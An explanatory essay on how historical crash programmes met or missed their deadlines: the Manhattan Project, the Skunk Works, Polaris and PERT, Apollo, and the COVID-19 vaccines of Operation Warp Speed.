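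Plutonium that stays in a reactor can absorb a neutron and become plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously and releases stray neutrons. Seaborg had warned of this. The first reactor-made plutonium reached Los Alamos from Oak Ridge in April 1944 (Morgan, 2021, *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*). Emilio Segrè's group found that it fissioned spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples made in a particle accelerator. Further tests gave the same result, and in July the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun.

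The project could not rely on uranium alone, because it expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by summer 1945, but enough plutonium for several (*Trinity by the Numbers*, 2021). The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives all around a plutonium core squeeze it until it becomes critical. This happens much faster than in a gun, so a stray neutron is less likely to start the chain reaction too early.

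A small group at Los Alamos, led by the physicist Seth Neddermeyer, had worked on implosion since 1943. The mathematician John von Neumann strengthened the case for the method late that year by showing that a faster, more even squeeze would need less plutonium. By the time the gun failed, the laboratory was therefore already calculating how the shock waves would move.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. One new division worked on the physics and design of the bomb, and another on the explosives. The blast had to compress the core evenly from every side, which nobody had done before. The design required explosive charges shaped to focus the shock waves, a source of neutrons at the centre, and electronics to fire all the detonators together. Teams tried several solutions to each problem at once.

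They also had to learn how to shape plutonium metal. According to *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021), metallurgists expected to use the months after July 1944 to measure its physical properties more systematically. Hanford's first reactor was almost complete by then.

The project is famous for skipping pilot plants, but one that it did build, the small reactor at Oak Ridge, gave it time to change the bomb's design. Los Alamos received no Hanford plutonium until February 1945. Without the Oak Ridge samples, its scientists might have discovered the flaw in the gun ten months later than they did, little over five months before the actual date of the first bomb test.

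### Groves, Oppenheimer and the contractors

The Army's first commander of the project, Colonel James Marshall, had delayed buying the Tennessee site. Groves took over on 17 September 1942 and within two days acted to obtain it. He also got the project a higher priority for scarce materials. According to a summary of his memoir in *Book Summaries*, he threatened to recommend that the government abandon the project if it didn't get one. The summary also reports an engineering firm's estimate that raising the priority, even to a level below the one he won, would shorten one construction job by three months.

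Groves reported to a small committee and had the President's support. Secrecy also freed him from many of the usual political constraints. Large companies built and ran most of the plants. DuPont took its contract for costs plus one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Its managers had told Groves that plutonium production by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

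Secrecy also kept people from learning what others were doing. Many workers did not find out what they had been making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Scientists accepted these limits less readily. Oppenheimer proposed a laboratory closed to the outside world where staff could talk freely among themselves, and Groves agreed. A weekly colloquium at Los Alamos let scientists hear about other groups' work. Groves valued it more for morale than for the information it spread.

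Keeping the Navy's thermal diffusion work separate from the bomb project may have delayed its use. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project, and Groves was not up to date on its research when Oppenheimer wrote to him in 1944. But lack of information only partly explains the delay. Bush and Conant had received reports on Abelson's thermal diffusion method in 1942 and had judged it too slow. They were assessing it as a complete route to a bomb, but it was eventually used as a first step for other plants.

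### Missed dates and rising costs

In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. By December he expected one in the first half of 1945. In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and small implosion bombs between April and June of that year if experiments went well. The uranium bomb was ready roughly on time, but the implosion bombs were late. Germany, the enemy that had prompted the project, surrendered in May 1945, before the United States had tested any bomb.

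Rising estimates of how much material a bomb would need caused some of the trouble. Theorists doubled their estimate in 1942. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated, and Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* compares the final cost of about $2 billion with Bush's early guess of $400 million. It adds that secrecy hid the overrun from most of Congress.

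### A departure from standard project management

The Manhattan Project's leaders could not define the system at the start because they did not know which materials or designs would work, so they relied on trial and error and tried several approaches in parallel. Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* (2010) that this departed from the phased approach that management textbooks usually advise, although later managers often cited the project as a founding example of their discipline. In a phased approach, a sponsor defines the goal and the system at the start, then approves each phase only when the previous one is complete.

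In 1959, Richard Nelson cited the bomb project as an example of the value of pursuing several solutions and selecting the best. Lenfle's 2011 study finds that this describes the project only until mid-1944, when none of the methods was on course to produce a bomb. There was too little enriched uranium for the gun-type bomb and no working design for a plutonium bomb. Groves and Oppenheimer got the project back on track by adding thermal diffusion, connecting the uranium enrichment plants in series, and moving staff from the gun design to implosion.

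They also kept the option of returning to work they had stopped. When Oppenheimer halted the plutonium gun, he told Groves that if Segrè's results were wrong, the laboratory should be able to resume work on it within the next month and lose no more than a month.

This account explains the 1944 recovery better than the idea of a simple race does. But Lenfle calls the project's uncertainty "unforeseeable", which is too strong for the plutonium problem, because Seaborg had warned of it and Los Alamos was already measuring spontaneous fission. The project was also unusually well funded, so its success does not show that the same methods would work on an ordinary budget. Lenfle acknowledges that nearly unlimited resources made it easier to pursue so many approaches.

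### Money, organisation and the knowledge that a bomb was possible

In the project's last months, the supply of uranium and plutonium limited the schedule more than bomb design did. Los Alamos froze the design of its uranium bomb in February 1945, but the bomb was not due for delivery until August because Oak Ridge was still producing the uranium. The implosion design was approved in March, and plutonium began to arrive in quantity only in May. Solving implosion faster would probably have brought the Trinity test forward by about two months at most. Starting the production plants earlier, or having fewer faults in them, could have saved more time.

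Money was therefore necessary, since it paid for the plants, for several attempts at the same problem, and for options that later mattered, such as the small implosion group. But by mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month and still had no certain route to a bomb before the war ended. The decisions made that summer made the earlier spending useful. Organisation probably saved months at that point, though nobody can measure how many, because there is no similar project with the same money and worse leadership to compare it with.

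Germany's failure shows that knowledge alone was not enough. German chemists had discovered fission, and by spring 1940 the country had set aside a large part of a Berlin research institute for uranium work. Gosling writes that the government never formed a coherent strategy. In notes reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he writes that the programme never got past the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942. The Americans did not know this until late in the war, so they were racing a competitor that had largely dropped out before Groves was appointed. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of money from that of organisation, because Germany did not commit either on the American scale.

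The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Its scientists had two advantages that the Americans had lacked: they knew from August 1945 that a bomb worked, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had been passing them information since 1942. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, a share of the population similar to the American one. The Soviet project still took four years from Hiroshima, longer than the 35 months between the Army's takeover and Trinity.

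The American and Soviet periods are hard to compare, because Soviet work began before 1945 and the war had devastated the country. But if stolen information and proof that a bomb was possible had removed the main obstacle, the Soviet Union should have needed much less time than the United States. In June 1945 American industrialists helped convince the government that the United States' lead was between three and ten years, based on how long they thought the Soviet Union would take to build the factories.

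## How did Cold War aerospace programmes meet their deadlines?

During the Cold War, the United States government often set deadlines for new aircraft, missiles and spacecraft before anyone had a finished design. Lockheed's Skunk Works, a division that built mostly secret aircraft, worked to these deadlines by keeping its teams very small and free from most outside supervision. The Navy's Polaris missile and NASA's Apollo Moon landings were too large for that approach. Their managers had to coordinate many firms, and they saved time by accepting a less capable first version and by combining or reordering tests.

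### The Skunk Works and its clocks

Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, a Lockheed engineer, set up the Skunk Works in 1943 to build the XP-80, a prototype jet fighter. Collison's list gives the time as 143 days. Johnson had at most 23 designers and 105 fabricators, according to *A Golden Age of Building?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. The division is also famous for quickly building the U-2, a spy plane for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which first flew about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it.

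Both counts stop at an early prototype. Later milestones, and the A-12, the CIA's successor to the U-2, give a wider range:

| Aircraft | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP-80 | Start of work, 26 June 1943 | Airframe ready, 16 November 1943 | 143 |
| XP-80 | Start of work, 26 June 1943 | First flight, 8 January 1944 | 196 |
| U-2 | Eisenhower's approval, 24 November 1954 | First flight, 1 August 1955 | 250 |
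| U-2 | Eisenhower's approval, 24 November 1954 | First flight over the Soviet Union, 4 July 1956 | 588 |
| A-12 | CIA's choice of Lockheed, 29 August 1959 | First flight, 26 April 1962 | 971 |
| A-12 | CIA's choice of Lockheed, 29 August 1959 | First spying mission, 31 May 1967 | 2,832 |

The XP-80 was not ready to fly after 143 days. Its air intakes collapsed during a ground run and wrecked the British engine, so Lockheed had to wait for a replacement. The Army then wanted a larger American engine, so Johnson's team enlarged and redesigned the aircraft. The fighter reached the Army in 1945, too late for combat in the Second World War.

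Earlier work also helped. Lockheed had studied jet fighters for several years before 1943. Months before Eisenhower approved the U-2, Johnson had offered the Air Force an early design for it, based on the body of his F-104 fighter. Pratt & Whitney already made a suitable engine.

The A-12 had much less to build on. It had to cruise at more than three times the speed of sound, which would overheat an ordinary aluminium airframe, so Lockheed built it mostly of titanium and had to learn how to cut and weld the metal. Some panels failed after six or seven weeks. Engineers eventually traced the fault to parts welded in July and August and washed in tap water, which was heavily chlorinated in summer. The aircraft first flew about a year late, with substitute engines because the intended ones were not ready. Its first mission came five years later, partly because the government had stopped sending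 spy planes over the Soviet Union.

### Johnson's working rules

Johnson wrote down 14 rules for managing a project, which the LessWrong essay reproduces. Four of them bear directly on time:

- Keep the team small. Johnson wanted 10 to 25 per cent of the usual number of people, so that fewer of them had to hear about, discuss and approve each decision.
- Keep the customer's office small too. A few officers with real authority can answer a question the same day, while a large office has to circulate it.
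- Make drawings simple and easy to change. Johnson also kept engineers within fifty feet of the assembly area, so a fabricator who found that a part didn't fit could fetch its designer and get a correction at once.
- Let the builders test the aircraft in flight. They learn about faults directly and can start on repairs without waiting for the customer's test report.

Other rules called for few written reports, prompt payment, and an advance list of the military specifications the aircraft would not meet. Johnson liked to tell how quickly he got approval for the XP-80. He and a general returned from lunch at two o'clock, and the general had a signed letter of intent ready in time for Johnson's 3:30 flight home.

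Most of these rules cut the waiting between one step and the next. They would do little for a project held up by a supplier, as the A-12 was when its engines were late. Nobody knows how many days the rules saved, because no one built the same aircraft under ordinary rules.

### A dispute over the Skunk Works story

*A Golden Age of Building?* is an essay about the Empire State Building, the Pentagon, the Skunk Works and SpaceX, written for its author's colleagues at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. It consists mostly of excerpts and identifies habits such as quick decisions by one leader, small teams, and designers who work beside builders. Its Skunk Works material comes largely from a memoir by Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson.

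One commenter called that part "significantly wrong throughout". The essay said the Air Force used the P-80 operationally for 40 years, but it soon began replacing the P-80 as a fighter and kept a modified version as a trainer. The essay also quoted Rich's claim that senior naval officers disliked the Sea Shadow, an experimental stealth ship, because commanding its four-man crew would bring little prestige. The commenter replied that the ship carried no weapons and served only to test its hull and automation.

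The main objection was to the story that the military rejected Lockheed's best work for being too advanced. A CIA engineer had said this of the SR-71, the Air Force's version of the A-12. The commenter pointed out that the Air Force had planned other aircraft with similar speed and height, the B-70 and the F-108, and that the government cancelled both because missiles had made speed and height a poor defence. People at the Skunk Works had an obvious interest in believing otherwise and offered no evidence. The essay's author corrected several passages but still thought it plausible that individual commanders' careers had influenced what the services bought.

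The commenter was right about the sales story but did not challenge the speed of the early projects, which is better documented. The CIA's declassified history of the U-2 and A-12, by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach, confirms the eight-month figure for the U-2. The agency was Lockheed's customer, so this is not a neutral account, but it also records that the A-12 ran late and over budget. Its dates contradict the essay's claim that the A-12 and SR-71 went "from idea to service in 20 months". The essay compares those 20 months with the time taken by the F-35 fighter, which it measures from the start of development in 1995 to full-rate production in 2021, a much later milestone than entry into service.

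The Skunk Works also had projects that its customers cancelled:

- Suntan, a hydrogen-fuelled spy plane, ended in the late 1950s after Johnson himself concluded that it could never fly far enough.
- The D-21, an unmanned spy aircraft, flew four missions over China and brought back no usable photographs. The government cancelled it in 1971.
- DarkStar, another unmanned spy aircraft, crashed on its second flight in 1996. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1999.
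- The X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable spacecraft, lost its place in NASA's plans in 2001, after a fuel tank made of composite material failed in a ground test. NASA had spent about $900 million on it.

DarkStar and the X-33 came long after Johnson retired, when the division may have followed his rules less closely, but he ran Suntan and the D-21 himself. Another commenter on the essay asked whether powerful, decisive managers improve projects or only make their results more extreme. If they only make results more extreme, they would be common among the failures as well as the greatest successes.

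### The office that ran Polaris

Polaris was a ballistic missile that a submarine could fire while submerged. Two Navy bureaus fought over which of them should develop a missile for use at sea, so in November 1955 the Navy gave the job to a new organisation, the Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn. The office started with 45 officers and 45 civilians, according to Watson's *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development* (1992).

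Raborn's programme had unusual authority. In an oral history, he recalled that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, gave him a letter granting it absolute priority over other Navy work. Anyone who could not meet one of Raborn's requests had to go with him to Burke at once, and only Burke could refuse it. Raborn carried the letter in his shirt pocket but had to show it only once or twice.

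Raborn used this authority to skip the usual competition for contracts. Each interested company got one day to present its ideas and had to name the engineers it would assign. His office picked the main contractors in about a month and put them under contract before telling the Secretary of the Navy. For about the first two years, the firms worked under short letter contracts, much as OSRD's contractors had. Raborn paid for parallel approaches to the hardest components. Five companies tried to make the gyroscopes and accelerometers that guided the missile, and only about two succeeded.

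The schedule required engineers to develop the missile, its guidance, the launcher and the submarine's navigation system at the same time. *SLBM*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that this meant sharply defining the interfaces, the agreed points where one part meets another. Once the launcher team knew the missile's dimensions and connections, for example, it could work without waiting for a finished missile. The office coordinated these interfaces itself, while other military programmes often paid a contractor to do this.

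### How the Navy brought the first patrol forward

In 1956 the Navy was still trying to adapt the Army's Jupiter missile. A version with solid fuel, which is safer on a ship than liquid fuel, would have weighed about 160,000 pounds, and a large submarine could have carried only four. Two developments that year made a much smaller missile possible. Researchers at a company near Washington mixed far more aluminium powder into solid fuel than textbooks recommended and got much more thrust from each pound of fuel. The physicist Edward Teller then predicted that lighter nuclear warheads would be available within a few years. The first version of the resulting missile, Polaris, weighed 28,800 pounds, and each submarine carried 16.

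The Secretary of Defense authorised Polaris in December 1956. The Navy first aimed for a missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles, but then accepted a lesser weapon so that it could have one sooner:

| Plan or result | Range (nautical miles) | Date at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of early 1957 | 1,500 | 1965 |
| Plan after Sputnik, interim missile | 1,200 | Early 1962 |
| Plan after Sputnik, full-range missile | 1,500 | Mid-1963 |
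| Result, Polaris A-1 | About 1,000 | November 1960 |
| Result, Polaris A-2 | 1,500 | 1962 |

The Navy had already begun to move the date earlier before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It had also accepted that the first missile might miss its target by about four miles, which was close enough to destroy a city but not a fortified military site. After Sputnik, Watson writes, there was no time to design a new submarine. Builders instead took attack submarines that were under construction, cut them in half, and inserted a section about 130 feet long for the missile tubes.

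Flight tests still turned up faults. In one test, part of a missile's second stage overheated. Engineers added insulation, but on later flights it stopped some ports from opening, so the second stage kept moving and bumped the warhead section. They then scored the insulation to let the ports open. According to FAS's *Polaris A1*, the USS George Washington made the first submerged launch on 20 July 1960 and began its first patrol on 15 November. The Navy retired this first version of the missile in October 1965.

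*Selling a Strategy* (Papadopoulos 2021), a paper by a Navy historian, describes the A-1 as three years early, and Raborn claimed to have saved three and a half years. Both figures use the Navy's own plan as the baseline, so they depend on how cautious that plan was. The lower goal explains the patrols between 1960 and 1962, but not why the A-2, which had the full range, still went to sea about three years before the original date. More money may be part of the reason, since the Secretary of Defense tripled the programme's funding after Sputnik.

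Raborn also argued that finishing early had saved "six and a half or seven billion dollars", because the programme was spending $1.2 billion a year. Three and a half years at that rate comes to $4.2 billion, and the saving would be that large only if a slower programme had spent just as much each year. The rest of the Navy certainly paid for the speed. Papadopoulos reports that Polaris took 97 per cent of the growth in the Navy's budget between 1956 and 1961, and that the Navy cancelled two other missiles and a seaplane to help fund it.

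### What PERT did for Polaris

The public explanation for Polaris's speed was a scheduling method called the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). In January 1960 the Navy's personnel magazine ran an article titled *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt*, SP being the Special Projects Office. The Navy developed PERT in 1958, after it had adopted the accelerated schedule.

The paper that introduced the method, *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, presents it as a way to measure progress, check whether plans were realistic, and predict the effect of changing them. Planners draw the project as a network of events, with arrows for the tasks that connect them. Engineers then estimate how long each task will take if all goes well (*a*), most probably (*m*), and if things go badly (*b*). PERT combines the three into an expected time:

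expected time = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

Suppose a valve will most likely take 6 weeks to design, but could take as few as 4 or as many as 14. Its expected time is (4 + 4 × 6 + 14) ÷ 6 = 7 weeks, one week more than the most likely figure, because the design could run 8 weeks over that figure but only 2 weeks under it. If testing will most likely take 5 weeks, but could take from 3 to 7, its expected time is 5 weeks, so design and testing together should take 12. A computer adds up the expected times along every chain of tasks in the network to find the longest, which is the critical path.

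The method also estimates the chance of meeting a deadline. For each task's standard deviation, a measure of spread, it uses a sixth of the gap between the best and worst cases. This gives about 1.7 weeks for design and 0.7 for testing. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.8 weeks for the whole chain. A deadline of 14 weeks is 1.1 standard deviations after the expected finish, so the chance of meeting it is about 87 per cent.

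That figure is too high if other chains are nearly as long. If a second, independent chain with the same estimates must also finish by week 14, the chance that both do is 0.87 × 0.87, or about 75 per cent. The basic method uses only the longest chain, so it would still give 87 per cent. The estimates are also guesses about work that nobody has done before.

In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky concluded that the Special Projects Office used PERT as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. He went further in a later summary, writing that PERT "had nothing directly to do with the technical success" of Polaris. The office's technical managers resisted PERT at first, but gave way once they realised that Raborn wanted only the appearance of using it.

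Sapolsky, quoted by Laufer and Jeffrey (2014), writes that it did not matter whether parts of the management system worked or even existed, as long as the right people believed in them for a time. That belief helped the office win money and priority, and it kept auditors away. PERT may therefore have saved time indirectly, by sparing engineers reviews that would have delayed them. This fits Raborn's own account of a constant campaign of briefings for congressional committees, budget officials and the White House. Other organisations copied the charts, and Government Executive's *The Best-Laid Plans* (1998) traces the government's systematic project planning back to them.

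### Testing the whole Saturn V at once

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By September 1963, when George Mueller took over NASA's human spaceflight programme, two of his staff put the chance of meeting that deadline at about one in ten.

The Saturn V Moon rocket had three stages that fired one after another. Wernher von Braun's team, which was developing it, planned to test the stages in steps. The first flights would have a working first stage with dummy stages on top, and later flights would add a working second stage and then a third. If a flight failed, engineers would know that the newest part was probably to blame. The team had tested the smaller Saturn I this way, launching it four times before it carried a working second stage.

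Mueller had worked on Air Force missiles, where engineers had already tried flying all the stages together. At the end of October 1963 he ordered that the first Saturn V fly with all three stages working and an Apollo spacecraft on top, an approach called "all-up" testing. Von Braun later wrote that the idea sounded reckless but that Mueller's reasoning was sound. Water is far denser than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water-filled dummy stages would be shorter than the real one and behave differently in flight. If the dummies had to be full size and hold hydrogen, NASA might as well use working stages that burned it.

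NASA had expected to put a crew on about the seventh Saturn V, but it put one on the third, which saved roughly four flights. At its fastest in 1969, NASA launched a Saturn V about every two months, so four more flights would have taken at least eight months. That would have delayed the first landing from July 1969 to March 1970 or later, past Kennedy's deadline.

All-up testing also delayed the first flight, which had to wait until the slowest stage was ready. The second stage ran late, and the first Saturn V did not fly until 9 November 1967. That flight went almost perfectly. On the next flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart.

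One engine failed because a flexible fuel line vibrated until it broke. Ground tests had missed the problem because air froze onto the cold line and damped the vibration. At high altitude there was almost no air to freeze. Engineers reproduced the fault in a vacuum chamber, replaced the line, and found a way to damp the shaking. NASA then put a crew on the next Saturn V without another unmanned test.

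### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, about three weeks before the planned first flight with a crew, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown inside their spacecraft on the launch pad. A fire broke out and killed all three. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the astronauts could not open the inward-opening hatch in time.

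NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board could not identify the spark for certain but thought it most probably came from faulty wiring. It listed the conditions that made the fire possible, including the oxygen, the amount of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and poor provision for escape. The list did not include schedule pressure, but the board did describe work that was behind schedule. The spacecraft had left the factory with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 after delivery. The board also found poor workmanship and quality control, and a failure to recognise the test as hazardous.

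Some participants blamed the schedule more directly, including Gene Kranz, a flight director, who recalled telling his staff after the fire that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule". The evidence doesn't show that a slower programme would have avoided the fire, since NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fire. But time pressure is a plausible reason why so many changes were still outstanding during a test with a crew on board.

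Apollo 7, the next attempt to fly a crew, launched in October 1968, about 20 months after the planned date of the first attempt. In the interval, NASA redesigned the spacecraft with a hatch that opened outwards, fewer flammable materials, and a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the pad. The delay set the Moon landing back by less than 20 months, because the Saturn V rocket and the lunar module, the landing craft, were not ready either.

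### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

By August 1968 the lunar module was holding up the Apollo programme. NASA had planned to test it in Earth orbit on Apollo 8 in December, but waiting for it would have delayed the flight into 1969. On 9 August George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft in Houston, proposed sending Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without the module. He also wanted to move quickly because American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon.

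The proposal to send Apollo 8 to the Moon without a lunar module changed the order of the tests. NASA had to practise navigation, communication and engine firings near the Moon before it could attempt a landing, and none of that required a lunar module. NASA could therefore do this work while engineers finished the module, instead of waiting for it. Flight planners and programmers had to prepare new trajectories and software within weeks, and the crew had to train for a different mission. NASA made its final decision only in November, after Apollo 7 had shown that the redesigned spacecraft worked.

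Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968, 134 days after Low's proposal, and orbited the Moon ten times. Collison's list gives the 134-day figure, which is a fair measure of how fast NASA could replan a flight and prepare a crew. The spacecraft took much longer, because NASA had chosen its builder on 28 November 1961, 2,580 days before the launch. The 134 days were about 5 per cent of that time.

Low's plan also removed a safeguard. A lunar module carried its own engine and oxygen, which a crew could use if the main spacecraft failed. Apollo 13's astronauts survived by using theirs after an oxygen tank exploded in April 1970. Apollo 8's crew had no lunar module to shelter in, and only one engine that could bring them home from lunar orbit.

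## How were COVID-19 vaccines developed in under a year?

In December 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised two COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use, one from the American firm Moderna and the other from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Scientists in China had published the genome of the virus eleven months earlier. As NASA had done with Apollo 8, the firms saved a lot of time by changing the order of the work. They carried out steps at the same time that are normally done one after another.

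### Two timelines

Both vaccines consist of messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein. A firm can design an mRNA vaccine from the virus's genome, without a sample of the virus. The table gives the number of days since 10 January 2020, when the genome appeared online.

| Step | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sequence final, 13 January (day 3) | Programme starts, 27 January (day 17) |
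| First doses shipped for a trial | 24 February (day 45) | – |
| First human trial begins | 16 March (day 66) | 23 April (day 104) |
| Phase 3, the large final trial, begins | 27 July (day 199) | 27 July (day 199) |
| First efficacy result | 16 November (day 311) | 9 November (day 304) |
| First authorisation | United States, 18 December (day 343) | United Kingdom, 2 December (day 327) |

Most of the Moderna dates come from Collison, and most of the others from BioNTech's *Project Lightspeed*, a company chronology. The start date of Moderna's first trial follows from Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, a company announcement. The two companies date the publication of the genome to 11 and 12 January, so their own counts are a day or two shorter than those given here.

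Moderna's vaccine took 343 days to design, test and get through regulatory review. Settling the sequence took 3 of those days, so an instant design by AI would have saved at most 3 days. Making and checking the first batch took another 42 days, and the first injection came 21 days later. Human trials and regulatory review took the remaining 277 days, or 81 per cent of the total.

*SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review article, reports that a vaccine traditionally takes more than ten years to go from the choice of a target and a platform (a reusable method of making vaccines) to approval. Moderna was more than 10 times as fast as that, and about 4 times as fast as the previous record of four years, which is given in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021).

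Both factors are too high, because an emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine on 23 August 2021, after 591 days. The factors are about 6 and 2.5 when measured to that date. The ten-year baseline also includes choosing a platform, which both firms had done long before 2020.

### Three problems solved before 2020

An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, and the immune system learns to recognise that protein. The idea dates from the 1990s, but ordinary mRNA breaks down quickly and can provoke an immune reaction of its own. Between 2005 and 2011, researchers made mRNA more stable and less likely to cause such a reaction, according to a timeline from NIAID, the US government's institute for infectious diseases. One method was to replace some of the mRNA's chemical building blocks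 with slightly altered ones.

The mRNA also has to get into the cell, so researchers enclosed it in a lipid nanoparticle, a tiny ball of fat. *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms* lists the particle's four standard ingredients. A positively charged lipid binds the negatively charged mRNA, cholesterol and a phospholipid give the particle its structure, and polyethylene glycol keeps the particles from clumping. By 2015 researchers had optimised these particles for carrying mRNA.

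The last problem was that the vaccine's target, the spike protein, changes shape when a coronavirus uses it to enter a cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has before entry. Researchers learned to lock such proteins into that earlier shape, first for a common respiratory virus in 2013 and by 2017 for the coronavirus that causes MERS. In the Pfizer vaccine, two altered amino acids keep the spike in this shape.

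This explains how Moderna could finish a design in three days. Moderna told its shareholders that it chose the full spike protein because the new virus resembled MERS, which it had worked on with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for two years. According to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, the partners wanted to know how fast they could respond to a new virus, and they agreed to begin a dry run once the genome was public. Moderna's previous record was ten months, for a vaccine against Zika.

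Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's chief executive, told a meeting of the AACR, an association of cancer researchers, that the company's cancer research had already given it a way to manufacture mRNA on demand. He started with a team of 40, according to Zimmer, Thomas and Gelles (2020). Knowing which protein to target was as important as having a vaccine platform, as shown by HIV research, which had produced no vaccine after decades.

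### Overlapping the trials

Vaccine developers usually finish animal studies before starting three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 looks at effectiveness and short-term side effects in up to several hundred, and phase 3 measures protection in thousands. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a GAO report to Congress, cites two firms' explanation that later phases are especially expensive, so firms prefer to see the results of each phase before paying for the next.

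In 2020 the firms started some stages of testing before finishing earlier ones. At least three of the six firms in the US government's programme began phase 1 before completing certain animal studies. They either relied on data from other vaccines on the same platform or ran the animal studies at the same time as the human ones. One firm already had more than ten toxicology studies of its platform and judged that it needed no separate ones for COVID-19. Every firm that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1.

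The firms also shortened the pauses between trial phases. One told GAO that it might normally take six months to review phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. BioNTech tested four candidates in its first trials, so it could choose the best without starting again.

All six firms still tested their vaccines on a small number of people before moving to thousands. One firm skipped the search for the smallest effective dose. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that was likely to work, and accepted that it might be larger than necessary. A larger dose means each batch vaccinates fewer people, which matters when supply is short.

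Regulators saved time by reading the evidence in instalments, a procedure called rolling review. BioNTech and Pfizer began sending data to the British regulator on 9 October. They had their final efficacy result on 18 November, and Britain authorised the vaccine 14 days later.

### Why infections set the pace of phase 3

In each phase 3 trial, half the volunteers received the vaccine and half received a placebo. The researchers then had to wait for volunteers to catch COVID-19 in daily life. Pfizer and BioNTech planned to do their final analysis once 164 volunteers had fallen ill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

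| | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 30,420 | 43,548 |
| Time between the two doses | 28 days | 21 days |
| Cases in the placebo group | 185 | 162 |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 11 | 8 |
| Efficacy | 94.1% | 95.0% |

Because the two groups in each trial were about the same size, the efficacy is roughly one minus the number of cases in the vaccine group divided by the number in the placebo group. For Moderna that is 1 − 11 ÷ 185, or 94 per cent.

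The time needed to collect these cases depended on how common the disease was. Moderna's placebo group had 56.5 cases per 1,000 people per year. At that rate, a group of 15,000 people has about 70 cases a month and reaches 150 in just over two months. If COVID-19 had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have taken about 21 months, or Moderna would have had to recruit ten times as many people. One person quoted by Zimmer and colleagues called the speed at which cases accumulated the only silver lining of an out-of-control epidemic.

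Some of the time phase 3 took did not depend on infections. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that Moderna gave first injections from 27 July to 23 October, so recruitment took 88 days. Each volunteer then waited 28 days for the second dose, and Moderna counted only cases that began at least 14 days after that.

### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments with a goal of 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. In February, a White House adviser had called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines that would back several candidates and could shift money to the most promising.

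The programme's leaders looked for candidates that could enter phase 3 between July and November and that a firm could manufacture at a scale of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They spread the risk by backing six publicly announced candidates on three platforms:

| Platform | In a licensed vaccine before? | Candidates | Status in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | No | Moderna; Pfizer and BioNTech | Authorised for emergency use |
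| Harmless virus that carries the spike gene | No | Janssen; AstraZeneca | In phase 3 |
| Purified spike protein | Yes | Novavax; Sanofi and GSK | Novavax in phase 3, Sanofi and GSK not yet |

The proven platform was the slowest. If a cautious official had backed only that one, there would have been no vaccine to distribute in December 2020. This is good evidence for pursuing several approaches in parallel when nobody can tell in advance which will be fastest.

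Warp Speed also paid firms to manufacture doses during trials. This was at-risk spending, because a failed trial would have made the doses worthless. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccine development, manufacture and distribution. Later totals are higher. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the programme's purchase orders alone at $29.2 billion. But delay was far more expensive. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion in economic and health losses through 2021, an average of more than $700 billion a month.

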